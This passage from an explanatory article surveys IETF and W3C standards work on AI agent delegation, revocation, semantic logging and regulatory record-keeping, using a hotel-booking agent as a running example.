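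Justin Richer, who wrote OAuth's introspection standard, said at the July BoF that passing on authority can also expand rights within a limited area. The hotel sub-agent might be able to see a hotel's private rates, for example, while the travel agent can't. A rule that authority can only shrink may therefore work for a spending limit but fail for access to data.

Dick Hardt, an editor of the core OAuth 2.0 specification, described AAuth, a design that groups many interactions under a "mission". The hotel booking could be one mission and the flight another. Hardie replied that a token showing which mission a request belongs to is different from a token that permits an action, and that designers should keep them separate. The distinction matters when the user cancels the hotel mission, because the payment stops only if the payment tool treats the end of a mission as a loss of permission.

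Under this division of work, no group is clearly responsible for revocation. DAWN excludes identity and trust, agentproto expects OAuth to handle authorization, WIMSE's draft also points to OAuth, and AUDIT would record revocations but not carry them out. OAuth has a revocation request, but only the client that holds the token can make it. Kathleen Moriarty, who had tried to find a compromise on the TLS extension, wrote in the July chat that people had already found that OAuth didn't fit and had proposed alternatives. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco still expected the OAuth group to do this work.

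### The W3C's community groups

Flanagan (2026) writes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the two bodies duplicate each other's AI work less than one might expect. Several W3C community groups discuss agents. Anyone can join these groups, but their reports are not W3C standards.

The AI Agent Protocol Community Group held meetings in late 2025 (W3C list archive, November 2025). In April 2026, the Credentials Community Group saw a demonstration of MCPI, a proposal to add identity, delegation and accountability to MCP, and agreed at the same meeting to ban bots from its mailing list (W3C minutes, 7 April 2026).

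Another group, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, concentrates on meaning. Its draft charter covers identity, delegation, what an agent intends to do, and "semantic logs". Without a shared vocabulary, two companies could both write "canceled" in their records when one meant that work had stopped and the other that someone had asked for it to stop. In the hotel example, that difference could decide who pays the €400. A shared vocabulary would also help AUDIT, but the draft charter does not require MCP or A2A developers to adopt one.

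### Laws that ask for records

AUDIT's supporters cite regulation as one reason for it. Kühlewind and Birkholz point to SOX, an American law on public companies' financial reporting, and PSD2, the EU's payments law, as rules that require companies to show who authorized a transaction. PSD2 directly affects the bank in the hotel example, because when a customer denies having authorized a payment, the payment provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately.

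At the July BoF, Thomas Hardjono raised a legal question related to Ihsanullah's durable owner. He asked whether the framework would cover ownership of agents, so that courts could assign liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a more general logging duty. AI systems it classifies as high-risk must record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither MCP nor A2A sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The act's list of high-risk uses does not include booking travel, however, and the duty doesn't require different companies' logs to use a common identifier. The hotel agent's operator could therefore keep its logs for six months voluntarily, and the bank still couldn't connect them to the user's approval.
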